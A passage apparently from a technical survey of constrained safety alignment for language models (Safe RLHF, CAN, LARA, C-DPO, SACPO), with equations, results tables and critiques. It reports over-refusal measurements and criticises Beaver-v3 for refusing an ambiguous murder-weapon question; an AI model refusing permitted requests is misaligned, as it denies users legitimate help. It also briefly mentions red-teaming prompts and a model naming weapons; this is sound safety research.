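Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained it for three rounds and called the results Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round they collected about 30,000 pairs of responses from the latest model, fitted new reward and cost models, and trained again. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also attacked the latest model and added 464 and then 636 of their prompts to the data. In one attack, they asked Beaver-v1 for the ideal murder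 weapon, and it suggested knives and pistols while explaining why it wouldn't answer.

On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. The two models were also compared head to head, with the results expressed as Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess:

| Judge | Gain in helpfulness | Gain in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 363.86 | 237.98 |
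| GPT-4 | 244.91 | 268.31 |

On the usual Elo scale, the human scores mean that people would prefer Beaver-v3 to Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

These improvements are large and don't depend on the cost model's own scores, but the evaluation closely resembles the training. Part of the evaluation set comes from the same red-teaming sessions that supplied training prompts, and the project's crowdworkers judged the responses. The starting model was also easy to improve, since more than half of its responses were harmful.

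Each round used the previous round's model as its reference model, so the KL penalty did not directly limit how far Beaver-v3 could move from Alpaca-7B. If the scores and λ had stayed the same and each round had reached its optimum, three rounds at β = 0.1 would have had the same effect as one round at β = 0.033.

### What the ablations isolate

Ordinary RLHF has no separate harm labels and no changing multiplier, and it needn't include red-teaming between rounds. Dai and colleagues did not train an ordinary RLHF model for three rounds with the same red-teaming, so the fall from 53.08% to 2.45% can't be credited to any one of these differences. Their smaller comparisons, which mostly use GPT-4 to measure win rates against Alpaca-7B, narrow things down:

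| Comparison | What differs from Safe RLHF | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One overall preference, trained with PPO | Labels, cost model and multiplier | Helpfulness rises, but harmlessness rises much less |
| Fixed weight on cost | Multiplier, and probably the KL weight | Worse balance at all seven weights |
| Safety classifier's score as the cost | No harmlessness rankings in the cost | Harmlessness rises much less |
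| Cost model without safety labels | No classification term | Poor accuracy on safety labels |

The first comparison uses responses from the first round, which rules out red-teaming as an explanation. It supports Safe RLHF as a whole, but can't separate the benefit of cleaner labels from the benefit of a constraint. The classifier comparison is more informative. A classifier mainly learns whether a response is safe, while rankings also distinguish between two unsafe responses or two safe ones. Training can therefore favor the safer responses even when every sampled response is unsafe. The last comparison concerns only the cost model and shows why a limit at zero needs the safety labels.

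The researchers credit red-teaming with making the later models more harmless. This is plausible, but those models also had an extra round of training and a stricter limit, and no comparison isolates the effect of red-teaming.

### Fixed and adaptive weights

The fixed-weight runs maximize r − νc, with ν held at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100 throughout training. Weights of 0.01, 0.5, 5, 10 and 100 improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues conclude that the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness should change during training.

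In theory, the multiplier λ doesn't need to adapt. When strong duality holds, the right fixed weight is the optimal λ, as *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) also shows. Adapting λ can find that weight, but a developer in the running example who fixed it at 0.637 from the start would be aiming for the same policy.

The reported advantage must therefore come from somewhere else. The coarse grid of weights may explain part of it. In the running example, the constrained optimum gives hazardous answers 36.4% of the time, while a weight of 0.5 gives them 46.8% of the time and a weight of 1 gives them 15.3% of the time. But a poorly chosen weight would make a model too harmless at the expense of helpfulness, or the reverse, not worse on both. If Safe RLHF really beat the moderate weights on both measures, the grid is not the whole explanation.

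A weaker KL penalty may also explain some of the over-optimization at high fixed weights. Safe RLHF divides its objective by 1 + λ, but Dai and colleagues define the fixed-weight score without this division. If they used the same β for both, the KL penalty at a fixed weight of 2 was only a third as strong, relative to reward, as it was in Safe RLHF at λ = 2. At a fixed weight of 100, the penalty would have had almost no effect.

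Training dynamics could matter too, because PPO doesn't reach the optimum exactly, and a multiplier λ that rises early and falls later takes the network along a different path than a fixed one would. That path isn't necessarily better, because Li and colleagues show that standard primal-dual methods may converge only on average, so the last policy can miss the optimum even when the problem is well behaved. Dai and colleagues compared models from different training steps and chose one from before the model became over-optimized. They did this for every method, but a run with a changing λ passes through more combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness, so it probably gives a better selection of models.

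A network that can't represent every distribution may also have good trade-offs that no fixed weight selects, because at every weight some other policy scores slightly higher on the weighted sum. According to the result by Paternain and colleagues, the loss from missing these trade-offs should be small if the network is flexible enough.

Finally, the difference may be partly noise. When Kim and colleagues repeated Safe RLHF with three random seeds, its average cost was −2.66 with a standard error of 0.63, about five times that of their own method, so a comparison based on one run per weight could easily mislead. A better test would fix the weight at the value where λ settles, retrain with a matched KL penalty, and repeat both versions with several seeds.

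The adaptive multiplier still has a practical advantage, because a developer can state a limit instead of trying seven weights. But the developer also has to choose the initial λ and its learning rate, and OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, warns that results are sensitive to both. Dai and colleagues changed these two settings and the limit between rounds.

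Several successors do without a changing multiplier. *BSO* (2026) describes three of them:

- CAN, the method from the one-shot paper, computes the best λ before training and then keeps it fixed.
- SACPO trains for helpfulness first and for safety afterwards.
- SafeDPO, the method of Kim and colleagues, swaps the labels on any pair in which the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe.

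*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also returns to a fixed penalty, applied only to costs above the limit. But a fixed weight doesn't guarantee good results. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the version of CAN that uses reward and cost models gave safe responses only 49.75% of the time at a weight of 2, the highest they tried. CAN learns from a fixed set of responses rather than from new samples, so this result doesn't directly test fixed weights in PPO.

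Other work keeps the separate cost model but changes other parts of the method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that accept images and adds an adjustable weight to the classification term. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost during text generation.

### Tests by other groups

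*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) reran Safe RLHF's objective on newer models, including Llama-3.2-3B. On a set of safety prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model 62.65% of the time and the starting model 6.02% of the time, and the rest were ties. This supports the general approach, but Chittepu and colleagues replaced PPO with a simpler algorithm and left out the classification term, so a cost of zero has no fixed meaning in their cost model.

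They also tested a stricter version of the method, which adds a safety margin to the average cost during training, then checks the finished model on separate prompts and rejects it if it fails. In one trial at each of five limits, their rerun of Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12, while the new method met all five.

When both models' responses were safe, the stricter version's response also earned the higher reward 70.21% of the time on Llama-3.2-3B and 92.2% on Qwen2.5-3B. A tighter constraint can't improve the best possible value of the objective, so either the stricter model had moved further from its reference model or the ordinary version had stopped short of its optimum. The second explanation would be further evidence that training dynamics can matter more than the formula being optimized.

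Kim and colleagues reran Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B after further fine-tuning on data from Dai and colleagues' group. It far outperformed every other method on helpfulness when scored with reward and cost models nearly identical to those used in training. The advantage disappeared with independently trained models or GPT-based judges, because the policy had overfit to the models used in training. The nearly identical cost model gave Safe RLHF a lower average cost than SafeDPO (−11.8 versus −7.7) but classified more of Safe RLHF's responses as unsafe (8.75% versus 4%).

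Five human raters then judged responses to 100 questions:

| Model | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43% | 86.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 93.2% | 49.7% |
| SafeDPO | 94.3% | 49.9% |

The gain in safety agrees with Dai and colleagues' results, but the change in helpfulness goes the other way. Much of the conflict comes from different definitions of helpfulness. Kim and colleagues told their raters that instructions for secretly abusing a pet were helpful but harmful, and that advice on managing frustration was harmless but unhelpful. They report that crowdworkers in Dai and colleagues' data often labeled the second kind of response both safe and helpful. Part of Dai and colleagues' 363.86-point gain in helpfulness may therefore come from crowdworkers rating graceful refusals as helpful.

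Developers often want a model to be less helpful on dangerous questions. Over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, is a separate problem. Kim and colleagues measured it with XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. Safe RLHF wholly or partly refused 3.2% of them, compared with 12.4% for SafeDPO, Kim and colleagues' own method. On the test's 200 unsafe prompts, Safe RLHF gave harmless responses 84.5% of the time and SafeDPO always did. The 3.2% figure is fairly credible, at least for a model with 7 billion parameters, because Kim and colleagues were reporting a result that favoured Safe RLHF over their own method.

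XSTest's harmless prompts have an obviously innocent meaning, but requests whose purpose is unclear, like the one in the running example, are harder to handle. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, argues that training a model either to comply or to refuse works badly for such requests, because a general answer may be safe where a detailed one is not. Safe RLHF can in principle reward the general answer, since its cost model scores the response as well as the prompt. Its published examples are less encouraging. Beaver-v3 refused to answer the question about the ideal murder weapon, which could have come from a crime novelist, and suggested contacting the police for information about weapons laws.

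## Computing the constrained target distribution for a language model

Unlike Safe RLHF, the constrained E-step of Liu and colleagues computes a complete target distribution before the network changes. Developers can apply this step to a language model that writes a single response, and parts of it become easier. The main difficulty is that they have to estimate the target from samples.

### A dual with one variable

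For a limit d on average cost, the target is

q(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β) / Z(x, λ)

where Z(x, λ) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, and λ is the only unknown. At a fixed λ, this is the posterior for ordinary reward training on the net score r − λc, and the highest value of that objective is β log Z for each prompt. Averaging over prompts and adding the term λd from the Lagrangian gives the dual function:

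g(λ) = λd + β E[log Z(x, λ)]

The right λ is the one that minimizes g. To find the slope, we differentiate β log Z, which gives β times the derivative of Z, divided by Z. Differentiating a term of Z multiplies it by −c/β, so β cancels and what remains is minus the average cost under q:

g′(λ) = d − E[c(x, y)]

The minimum is where the average cost equals the limit, unless the limit already holds at λ = 0.

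For the curvature, a small rise in λ changes each probability q(y | x) at the rate q(y | x) × (E[c] − c(x, y)) / β, so expensive responses lose probability and cheap ones gain it. The average cost therefore falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost divided by β:

g″(λ) = E[Var(c(x, y))] / β

The variance is over the target's responses to one prompt, and E averages it over prompts. Because a variance can't be negative, the average cost never rises with λ, and a binary search will find the λ that meets the limit. In the running example, the average cost is 1.40 at λ = 0 and −0.71 at λ = 1. Trying λ = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625 gives average costs of 0.34, −0.26 and 0.03, and further halving leads to λ = 0.637. At that λ, g equals 2.04, the best value of the RLHF objective within the limit, compared with 2.52 when there is no limit. The curvature is 2.37, so lowering the limit by 0.1 raises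 λ by about 0.04. If all the responses had nearly the same cost, the curvature would be close to zero and the same change in the limit could change λ a lot.

Latham and Moharrami derive the same one-variable problem for scores estimated from a fixed set of comparisons, and bound how much errors in the scores can distort the problem.

### What becomes easier than in robotics

The target has the same formula as CVPO's, but it replaces the current policy with the reference model, the values of an action with the scores of a complete response, and the temperature η with β. CVPO's dual has two variables because CVPO also solves for η.

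Using scores instead of values saves the most work. CVPO must predict future reward and cost, and Liu and colleagues call better estimates of future violations an important topic for further research. The developer only has to run the cost model once on a finished response, so the constraint in this step is exact for that cost model, even if its estimate of the harm is wrong.

With a fixed reference model and fixed scores, one target also replaces CVPO's repeated rounds, although the network must still learn to match it.

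### Solving for λ before training

CAN, the method in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* by Huang, Li and colleagues, minimizes this dual and then trains the language model once on the combined score. It requires the average cost to fall a chosen margin below the reference model's, so comparisons are enough to define the limit. In the running example, a limit of 0 equals a margin of 0.3.

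MoCAN, the version that uses a reward model and a cost model, draws responses from the reference model and scores each one for reward r and cost c. For any trial value of λ, it gives each response the weight exp((r − λc)/β) and rescales the weights for each prompt to sum to one. The weighted average cost then gives an estimate of the dual's slope. A new λ changes only the weights, so MoCAN can reuse the same responses for every λ, margin and β, whereas Safe RLHF needs fresh responses from the latest model each time it updates λ.

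Huang and colleagues assume Slater's condition and bounded scores. As with CVPO, λ is unique only if costs differ between responses. They also bound the effect of an inaccurate cost model. If its estimate of the difference in cost between two of the reference model's responses has a root-mean-square error of ε, the true average cost can miss the margin by at most ε times a factor that grows as the target moves away from the reference model. In the running example the factor is about 1.5, so an ε of 0.5 allows a miss of up to 0.76. The factor grows because ε measures error on responses that the reference model usually writes, while the target may give more probability to others.

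For their experiments they used a reproduction of Alpaca-7B and the first-round reward and cost models of Dai and colleagues, with β = 0.1. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and predicted how far each of eight values of λ would reduce the average cost. They then trained a model at each value and measured the reduction:

| λ | Predicted reduction in cost | Measured reduction (95% interval) |
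|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the measured interval, and in the other two cases the trained model had a lower cost than predicted. Even the failure at λ = 0.10 was predictable. Cost had so little weight there that training made the model more harmful. I think this is the best evidence that the constrained E-step works for language models, because the predictions were calculated before training. The same cost model produced both columns, so this is evidence about optimization rather than safety. A large fall in average cost can also leave many unsafe responses, as Kim and colleagues found when they tested MoCAN.

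With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, MoCAN gave the best safety at any given level of helpfulness, ahead of Beaver-v1 and of models trained for helpfulness or safety alone. Each model took about 15 hours to train on one GPU. Huang and colleagues estimated 40 to 60 hours for Safe RLHF by extrapolating from a different method, because Dai and colleagues did not report a running time.

PeCAN, the other version, needs no reward or cost model. It trains one language model for helpfulness alone and another for safety alone, then recovers the scores from their probabilities. In the running example, a model trained only for safety at β = 1 would refuse 62.6% of the time, answer carefully 34.5% of the time and give hazardous answers 2.9% of the time. Dividing these by the reference probabilities and taking logarithms gives 1.14, 0.14 and −2.86. These are the negated costs (2, 1 and −2) minus 0.86, a constant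 that doesn't affect margins. PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN, partly because real training doesn't reach the exact posterior, and the recovered scores predicted human preferences less reliably than the reward and cost models did.

### Choosing among finished responses

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) presents LARA, a method that requires no training. LARA finds λ by binary search and uses it while the model is answering. In its main form, called Best-of-N, the unchanged model writes N complete responses and the user receives the one with the highest r − λc. The experiments use N = 20, so each request requires generating twenty responses and scoring each with two models.

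They tested LARA on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, after fine-tuning both to follow instructions. To set λ, they drew 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of those prompts, which took about two minutes, and kept a value near the top of the resulting range (the 97.5th percentile) as a precaution. For Llama, they also varied the limit:

| Cost limit | λ | Average cost |
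|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none found | – |

The average cost stayed just under each limit that could be met. These averages don't measure how safe the responses were. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues describe a cost model fitted to comparisons, with no safety labels to set its zero point, and they used a limit of −4 for Llama but 0.8 for Qwen.

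They also present λ as the exact solution for Best-of-N, which overstates how closely Best-of-N matches the target distribution. Best-of-N returns only the top-scoring response, while the target also gives lower-scoring responses some probability. In the running example at λ = 0.637, the careful answer has the highest net score, so Best-of-20 would return it 99.9% of the time, and the average cost would be −1, compared with the limit of 0. Below λ = 1/3, Best-of-20 would almost always return the hazardous answer, and the average cost would be 2. The average cost would fall between these values only at λ = 1/3, where the two answers tie.

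With many prompts, the jumps occur at different values of λ and average out, which partly explains the smooth results for Llama. Another likely reason is that when β is small, nearly all the weight in a calibration sample of twenty falls on the best response. The search then tunes λ for the Best-of-20 rule rather than for the target distribution. This would explain the advice to generate at least as many responses per request as in calibration. Picking one of the twenty at random, with probability proportional to exp((r − λc)/β), would come closer to the target.

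On 1,024 test prompts, they compared LARA at λ = 0.6 for Llama with other methods, using separate reward and cost models to score the responses. Among the methods that leave the model unchanged, best-of-20 had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Ignoring cost gave very harmful responses, while raising λ to 2 made responses less helpful and only slightly safer. Safe RLHF still had the best balance overall, so training seems worthwhile.

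GPT-4o-mini also put Safe RLHF first, but its ratings of the Best-of-20 responses hardly changed between λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. Across all methods and values of λ, its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues conclude that GPT merges the two into a general impression of quality, and recommend relying on the separate models. They may be right, but the separate models come from Dai and colleagues' group, as does the dataset behind LARA's own cost model, so they could share that model's mistakes and reward changes that don't affect actual harm. Human ratings at the three values of λ would help settle the matter.

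### Estimating the target from a few samples

MoCAN and LARA replace the sum over all responses with an average over a sample. The estimate of Z is correct on average, but its logarithm tends to be too low (*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, 2026). *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that this error shrinks in proportion to the number of samples.

With few responses per prompt, there are few alternatives to shift probability towards, so the estimated cost falls too slowly as λ rises and the search sets λ too high. With only one response per prompt, the rescaled weight is always 1, and the estimated cost stays at the reference model's average for every λ. That average is 0.3 in the running example, so no λ would appear to meet the limit. With two responses to each of many such prompts, the search would settle on λ = 0.82 instead of 0.637, and with twenty on about 0.65.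 The error is on the side of caution, since at λ = 0.82 the true target has an average cost of −0.40, well under the limit, but it gives up some reward unnecessarily.

Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern. They overestimated λ with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for large margins, but about 600 prompts were enough. LARA's 20 responses per prompt would be too few by this standard, although they suit a method that chooses among 20 responses.

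The theory offers little help in choosing the sample size. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues prove that their estimate of λ approaches the true value as prompts and responses increase, but their bound contains the factor

exp(4(R + ΛC) / β) / √K

where K is the number of responses per prompt, R and C are the largest possible reward and cost in absolute value, and Λ is the highest λ in the search. For the running example with Λ = 1, the exponential is about 485 million. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 in the average cost would take more than 10¹⁹ responses per prompt, although twenty are plenty. At β = 0.1, the exponent would be ten times larger.

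The bound is far too pessimistic here, but the estimate can still be unreliable when β is small compared with the range of scores. One rare response with a very high score can then outweigh all the others, so the estimate depends on whether the sample happens to include it.

### When every sample is unsafe

Reweighting can only shift probability among the responses in the sample, so even accurate weights can't recover a kind of response that the sample lacks. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) separates this problem from errors in Z. If the reference model produces a needed kind of response with probability p, a sample of N responses misses it with probability (1 − p)^N.

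In the running example, half of the reference model's responses are safe, so a sample of twenty almost always contains a safe one. But suppose an attacker finds a prompt that gets a safe response only 1% of the time. Twenty sampled responses would then all be unsafe 82% of the time, and 128 would all be unsafe 28% of the time. It takes about 300 responses to have a 95% chance of at least one safe one. When every sampled response is unsafe, Best-of-N returns an unsafe one at any λ. The exact target could still be mostly safe, because it includes the safe responses that the sample missed.

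This also affects how to interpret LARA's failure at a limit of −5. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues call that limit infeasible for the base model, but the search can show only that no reweighting of the sampled responses meets it. Reweighting can't lower the cost below that of always choosing the lowest-cost response among the twenty, and a larger sample would probably contain responses with even lower costs.

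Training may do better than the samples suggest, because a network can learn from prompts that have safe responses and generalize to prompts that don't. A developer who can't rely on this could add safe responses written by people or by another model. Not all the samples would then come from the reference model, so the weights would need correcting.

### New prompts, partial responses and longer tasks

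The search makes the average cost meet the limit on the calibration prompts, but users may send different kinds of prompts. Suppose λ is 0.637, and users send a prompt to which the reference model refuses 10% of the time, answers carefully 20% and gives a hazardous answer 70%. With the same scores as before, the target has 55.5% hazardous answers and an average cost of 0.61. LARA's cautious choice of λ is meant to allow for such differences, but resampling the calibration prompts can't reveal a kind of request that isn't among them. A better check would use prompts from actual use. Before training, a developer could also test the target on fresh prompts, which is a stricter version of the check that Yan uses.

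LARA can also guide a model token by token. This avoids writing twenty full responses, but it no longer samples from the target distribution. The exact probability of the next token depends on every way the response might continue. Suppose the careful and hazardous answers begin with the same word. The correct score for that word is β times the logarithm of the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over the two continuations, or 2.17 in the running example. CD-Q, the best of the token-level methods in LARA's tests, estimates the plain average of r − λc, which is 2.07. At β = 0.1 and the same λ, the correct score would be 2.54, while the plain average would still be 2.07. Two other methods, ARGS and PARGS, have no sound estimate of how a partial response will turn out, and their responses were less helpful than the starting model's. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that LARA is only a heuristic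 when applied token by token.

The advantage over robotics disappears when a language model acts as an agent over many steps. The harm from deleting a file may depend on whether a backup exists and on what the agent does next, so the cost of the command can't be determined from the command alone. The developer could train networks to predict future costs, as CVPO does, but would face the same estimation errors. Scoring complete transcripts avoids those predictions, but reweighting the transcripts would favour risky actions that happened to turn out well.

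## Training the language model to match the constrained target

Solving for λ gives a target distribution, and the developer then has to train a network to match it. CVPO does this by weighted maximum likelihood, which for a language model is ordinary fine-tuning on weighted responses, so the M-step needs no new mathematics. Most developers of language models use policy gradients or preference losses instead. All of these methods can reach the same target if the network is flexible enough, but if it isn't, the choice of method can determine whether the trained model meets the cost limit.

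### Weighted likelihood and policy gradients

Weighted likelihood trains on responses sampled from the reference model. It gives each response the same rescaled weight as in MoCAN, proportional to exp((r − λc)/β), and maximizes the weighted sum of log π(y | x). This minimizes the forward KL from the target to the policy. In the running example, the target for a cost limit of 0 has 9.3% refusals, 54.3% careful answers and 36.4% hazardous answers. The corresponding weights count a careful answer 2.5 times as much as a hazardous one and 3.9 times as much as a refusal. Because no weight is negative, the network still learns to imitate hazardous answers, which become rarer only because careful answers count for more.

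A policy gradient method uses responses that the model writes during training, and scores each one as

r(x, y) − λc(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Training makes a response more probable if it scores above the average for its prompt, and less probable if it scores below. This reduces the reverse KL divergence from the policy to the target. At the start, a careful answer scores 2.64, a hazardous one 1.73 and a refusal 1.27, with an average of 1.91, so the first updates make hazardous answers less probable. Once the policy matches the target, all three score 2.04, so their probabilities stop changing.

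*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares the noise in forward-KL and reverse-KL updates. It studies distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher, whose distribution has the same role as the target here. When the student already matches the teacher, reverse-KL updates have no noise because every response scores the same, while forward-KL updates stay noisy because each batch contains a different mix of responses. But when the student often writes responses that are very unlikely under the teacher, reverse-KL updates can be noisier than forward-KL updates by an arbitrarily large factor.

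This suggests using weighted likelihood early on, while the policy is far from the target, and then a policy gradient to finish. In the extreme case, where the target excludes unsafe responses altogether, a policy gradient would have to score every unsafe response at minus infinity, whereas weighted likelihood gives it a weight of zero.

### Direct preference losses

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, inverts the formula for the reward posterior. Taking the logarithm of π* = π₀ exp(r/β) / Z and rearranging gives

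r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, but the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(β log(π*(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log(π*(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)))

DPO puts the network π in place of π* and chooses the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other, the loss is

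−E[log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)))]

Training needs no reward model and no new samples. We can check the formula on the running example, where 80.6% of answers under the reward posterior are hazardous and 17.8% are careful. Their log ratios to the reference model are 0.48 and −0.52. These differ by 1, the gap in reward, and σ(1) gives the 73% preference for the hazardous answer.

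A cost limit makes this harder. The constrained target is the posterior for r − λc, but *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* points out that nobody has data comparing responses by r − λc. People compare responses for helpfulness and for harm separately.

The loss also depends only on the ratios between the probabilities of responses that appear together in the data. Suppose every pair in the running example compares a careful answer with a hazardous one. A model that matches the constrained target then has the same loss as any model with the same ratio of careful to hazardous answers, whether that model refuses 90% of the time or never refuses. The model that never refuses has an average cost of 0.20, which is over the limit. A low preference loss therefore doesn't show that a model meets a limit on average cost.

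### Expectation-maximization for language models

Researchers have applied both steps of expectation-maximization to language models, though without a cost limit. EMPG, the method in *An Expectation-Maximization Perspective on Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, treats the chain of reasoning behind an answer as the hidden data. Its target is the current model's distribution over chains of reasoning, multiplied by the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the target is the current model's distribution conditioned on the answer being correct. The average reward never falls from one round to the next, as long as the E-step is exact and the M-step improves the evidence lower bound.

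The practical algorithm subtracts the batch average from the rewards, so chains of reasoning with below-average rewards get negative weights, which a true M-step never assigns. The first update on each new batch is also identical to an ordinary policy gradient step, and the two diverge only as training reuses the batch. On two sets of mathematics problems and four Qwen2.5 models, EMPG's scores ranged from 0.8 points below to 3.9 points above those of GRPO, a standard algorithm for reasoning tasks, excluding one run in which GRPO failed to learn. The results suggest that the expectation-maximization view leads to a workable algorithm, but they don't isolate the benefit of weighted likelihood.

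*Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024), co-written by several of MPO's developers, shows that the usual M-step, weighted likelihood, drops every rejected response when labels are yes-or-no. This would lose nothing with unlimited samples. But if nineteen of twenty responses to a prompt fail, the network learns from only one example, and if all twenty fail, it learns nothing about that prompt.

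They recover the lost information by writing the probability of success as one minus the probability of failure. Substituting this into the M-step gives an objective that needs only rejected responses:

−E[log π(y | x)] − w KL(π₀ ‖ π)

The average is over rejected responses, which the first term makes less probable, while the KL term keeps the rest of the model's behavior close to the reference. Suppose people reject hazardous answers, which are half of the reference model's output, and accept the rest. The derivation sets the KL weight w to one divided by the rejected share, or 2. The best policy is then exactly the reference model with the hazardous answers removed, which gives 40% refusals and 60% careful answers. At w = 4, a third of the responses would still be hazardous. At w = 1, the objective has no maximum, because training can keep raising it by pushing the probability of hazardous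 answers closer to zero. In a real network, doing so would probably damage other responses too. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues replace the exact weight, which differs between prompts, with a single tuned value. They report stable learning from negative feedback alone, as long as the KL term is present.

When every sampled response to a prompt is unsafe, the exponential weights still sum to one, so weighted likelihood would train the network to imitate the least bad of the unsafe responses. A negative term would at least move the network away from them.

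Repeating the two steps, with each new model as the next prior, can also reduce the variety of the model's responses. Huang, Yan and colleagues consider a model that repeatedly trains on its own samples, with the same reward for every response. The model should not change on average, but chance differences in which responses it samples accumulate. They prove that the expected variety falls under a condition on the shape of the entropy. As an extreme example, suppose a model gives two responses equally often, and we refit it exactly to two of its own samples. It has a 50% chance of permanently losing one of the responses. Training towards one fixed target, computed from a fixed reference model, avoids this drift.

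### Preference losses with a cost limit

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) generates the missing comparisons artificially. The method, C-DPO, first needs a reward model and a cost model. For a given λ, it scores both responses in each recorded pair by r − λc and samples a new winner with the probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula. At λ = 0.637 in the running example, the careful answer would beat the hazardous one 71% of the time, although people judging helpfulness would choose the hazardous one 73% of the time. C-DPO then trains the language model on the new labels using DPO. If the trained model's average cost is above the limit, C-DPO raises λ and repeats the cycle.

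They tested models based on Llama-2-7B with a cost limit of 0, using five responses to each of 2,000 prompts:

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

C-DPO at λ = 0.4 met the cost limit with far more reward than Beaver-v1, the first-round Safe RLHF model. But Beaver-v1's cost was far below the limit, so its lower reward partly reflects greater safety. The C-DPO run at λ = 1 is a fairer comparison. Its reward was 2.5 higher than Beaver-v1's and its cost was 2.2 higher, although Beaver-v1 started from a different model. At λ = 0.4, C-DPO's average cost was −0.58 with a spread of ±16.70, so many individual responses were almost certainly unsafe.

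*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents SACPO, a method that needs no combined labels. Because exp((r − λc)/β) equals exp(r/β) times exp(−λc/β), training can apply the two factors one after the other. SACPO first trains on helpfulness comparisons with coefficient β. It then makes the result the new reference model and trains on harmlessness comparisons with coefficient β/λ. In the running example, the first stage raises the share of hazardous answers from 50% to 80.6%, and the second lowers it to 36.4%. In the opposite order, the share would fall to 9.8% and then rise to the same 36.4%.

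The two sets of comparisons needn't share any prompts, and either stage can use a different loss, such as one that needs only good-or-bad labels. But the developer must know λ in advance, and the result is exact only if each stage reaches its optimum. Wachi and colleagues report that SACPO improved Alpaca-7B more than Safe RLHF did on both helpfulness and harmlessness. In Kim and colleagues' tests on XSTest, SACPO refused 2.4% of the harmless prompts and responded harmlessly to 86% of the unsafe ones, close to Safe RLHF's results.

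Primal-dual DPO arrives at the same second stage by a different derivation. It also trains a model for helpfulness first, which we can call π_r, and recovers the rewards from that model's log ratios. Substituting them into the Bradley-Terry formula for harm gives

P(y₁ more harmful than y₂ | x) = σ((β/λ) × [log(π_r(y₁ | x) / π(y₁ | x)) − log(π_r(y₂ | x) / π(y₂ | x))])

The original reference model cancels out, leaving DPO on harmlessness comparisons with π_r as the reference model and β/λ as the coefficient, exactly as in SACPO. The released SACPO model used settings equivalent to λ = 4, a value also used in the primal-dual experiments, so any difference between those two runs must come from details of training.

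*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* introduces a rule for adjusting λ using an estimate of the cost. After each round, people label a sample of the model's responses as safe or unsafe, several times each, and the share of unsafe labels estimates the cost. The paper proves that the lost reward and the excess cost both shrink towards zero with more rounds and labels. The proof assumes that the comparisons cover the relevant responses well enough, and it doesn't account for the limits of a real network.

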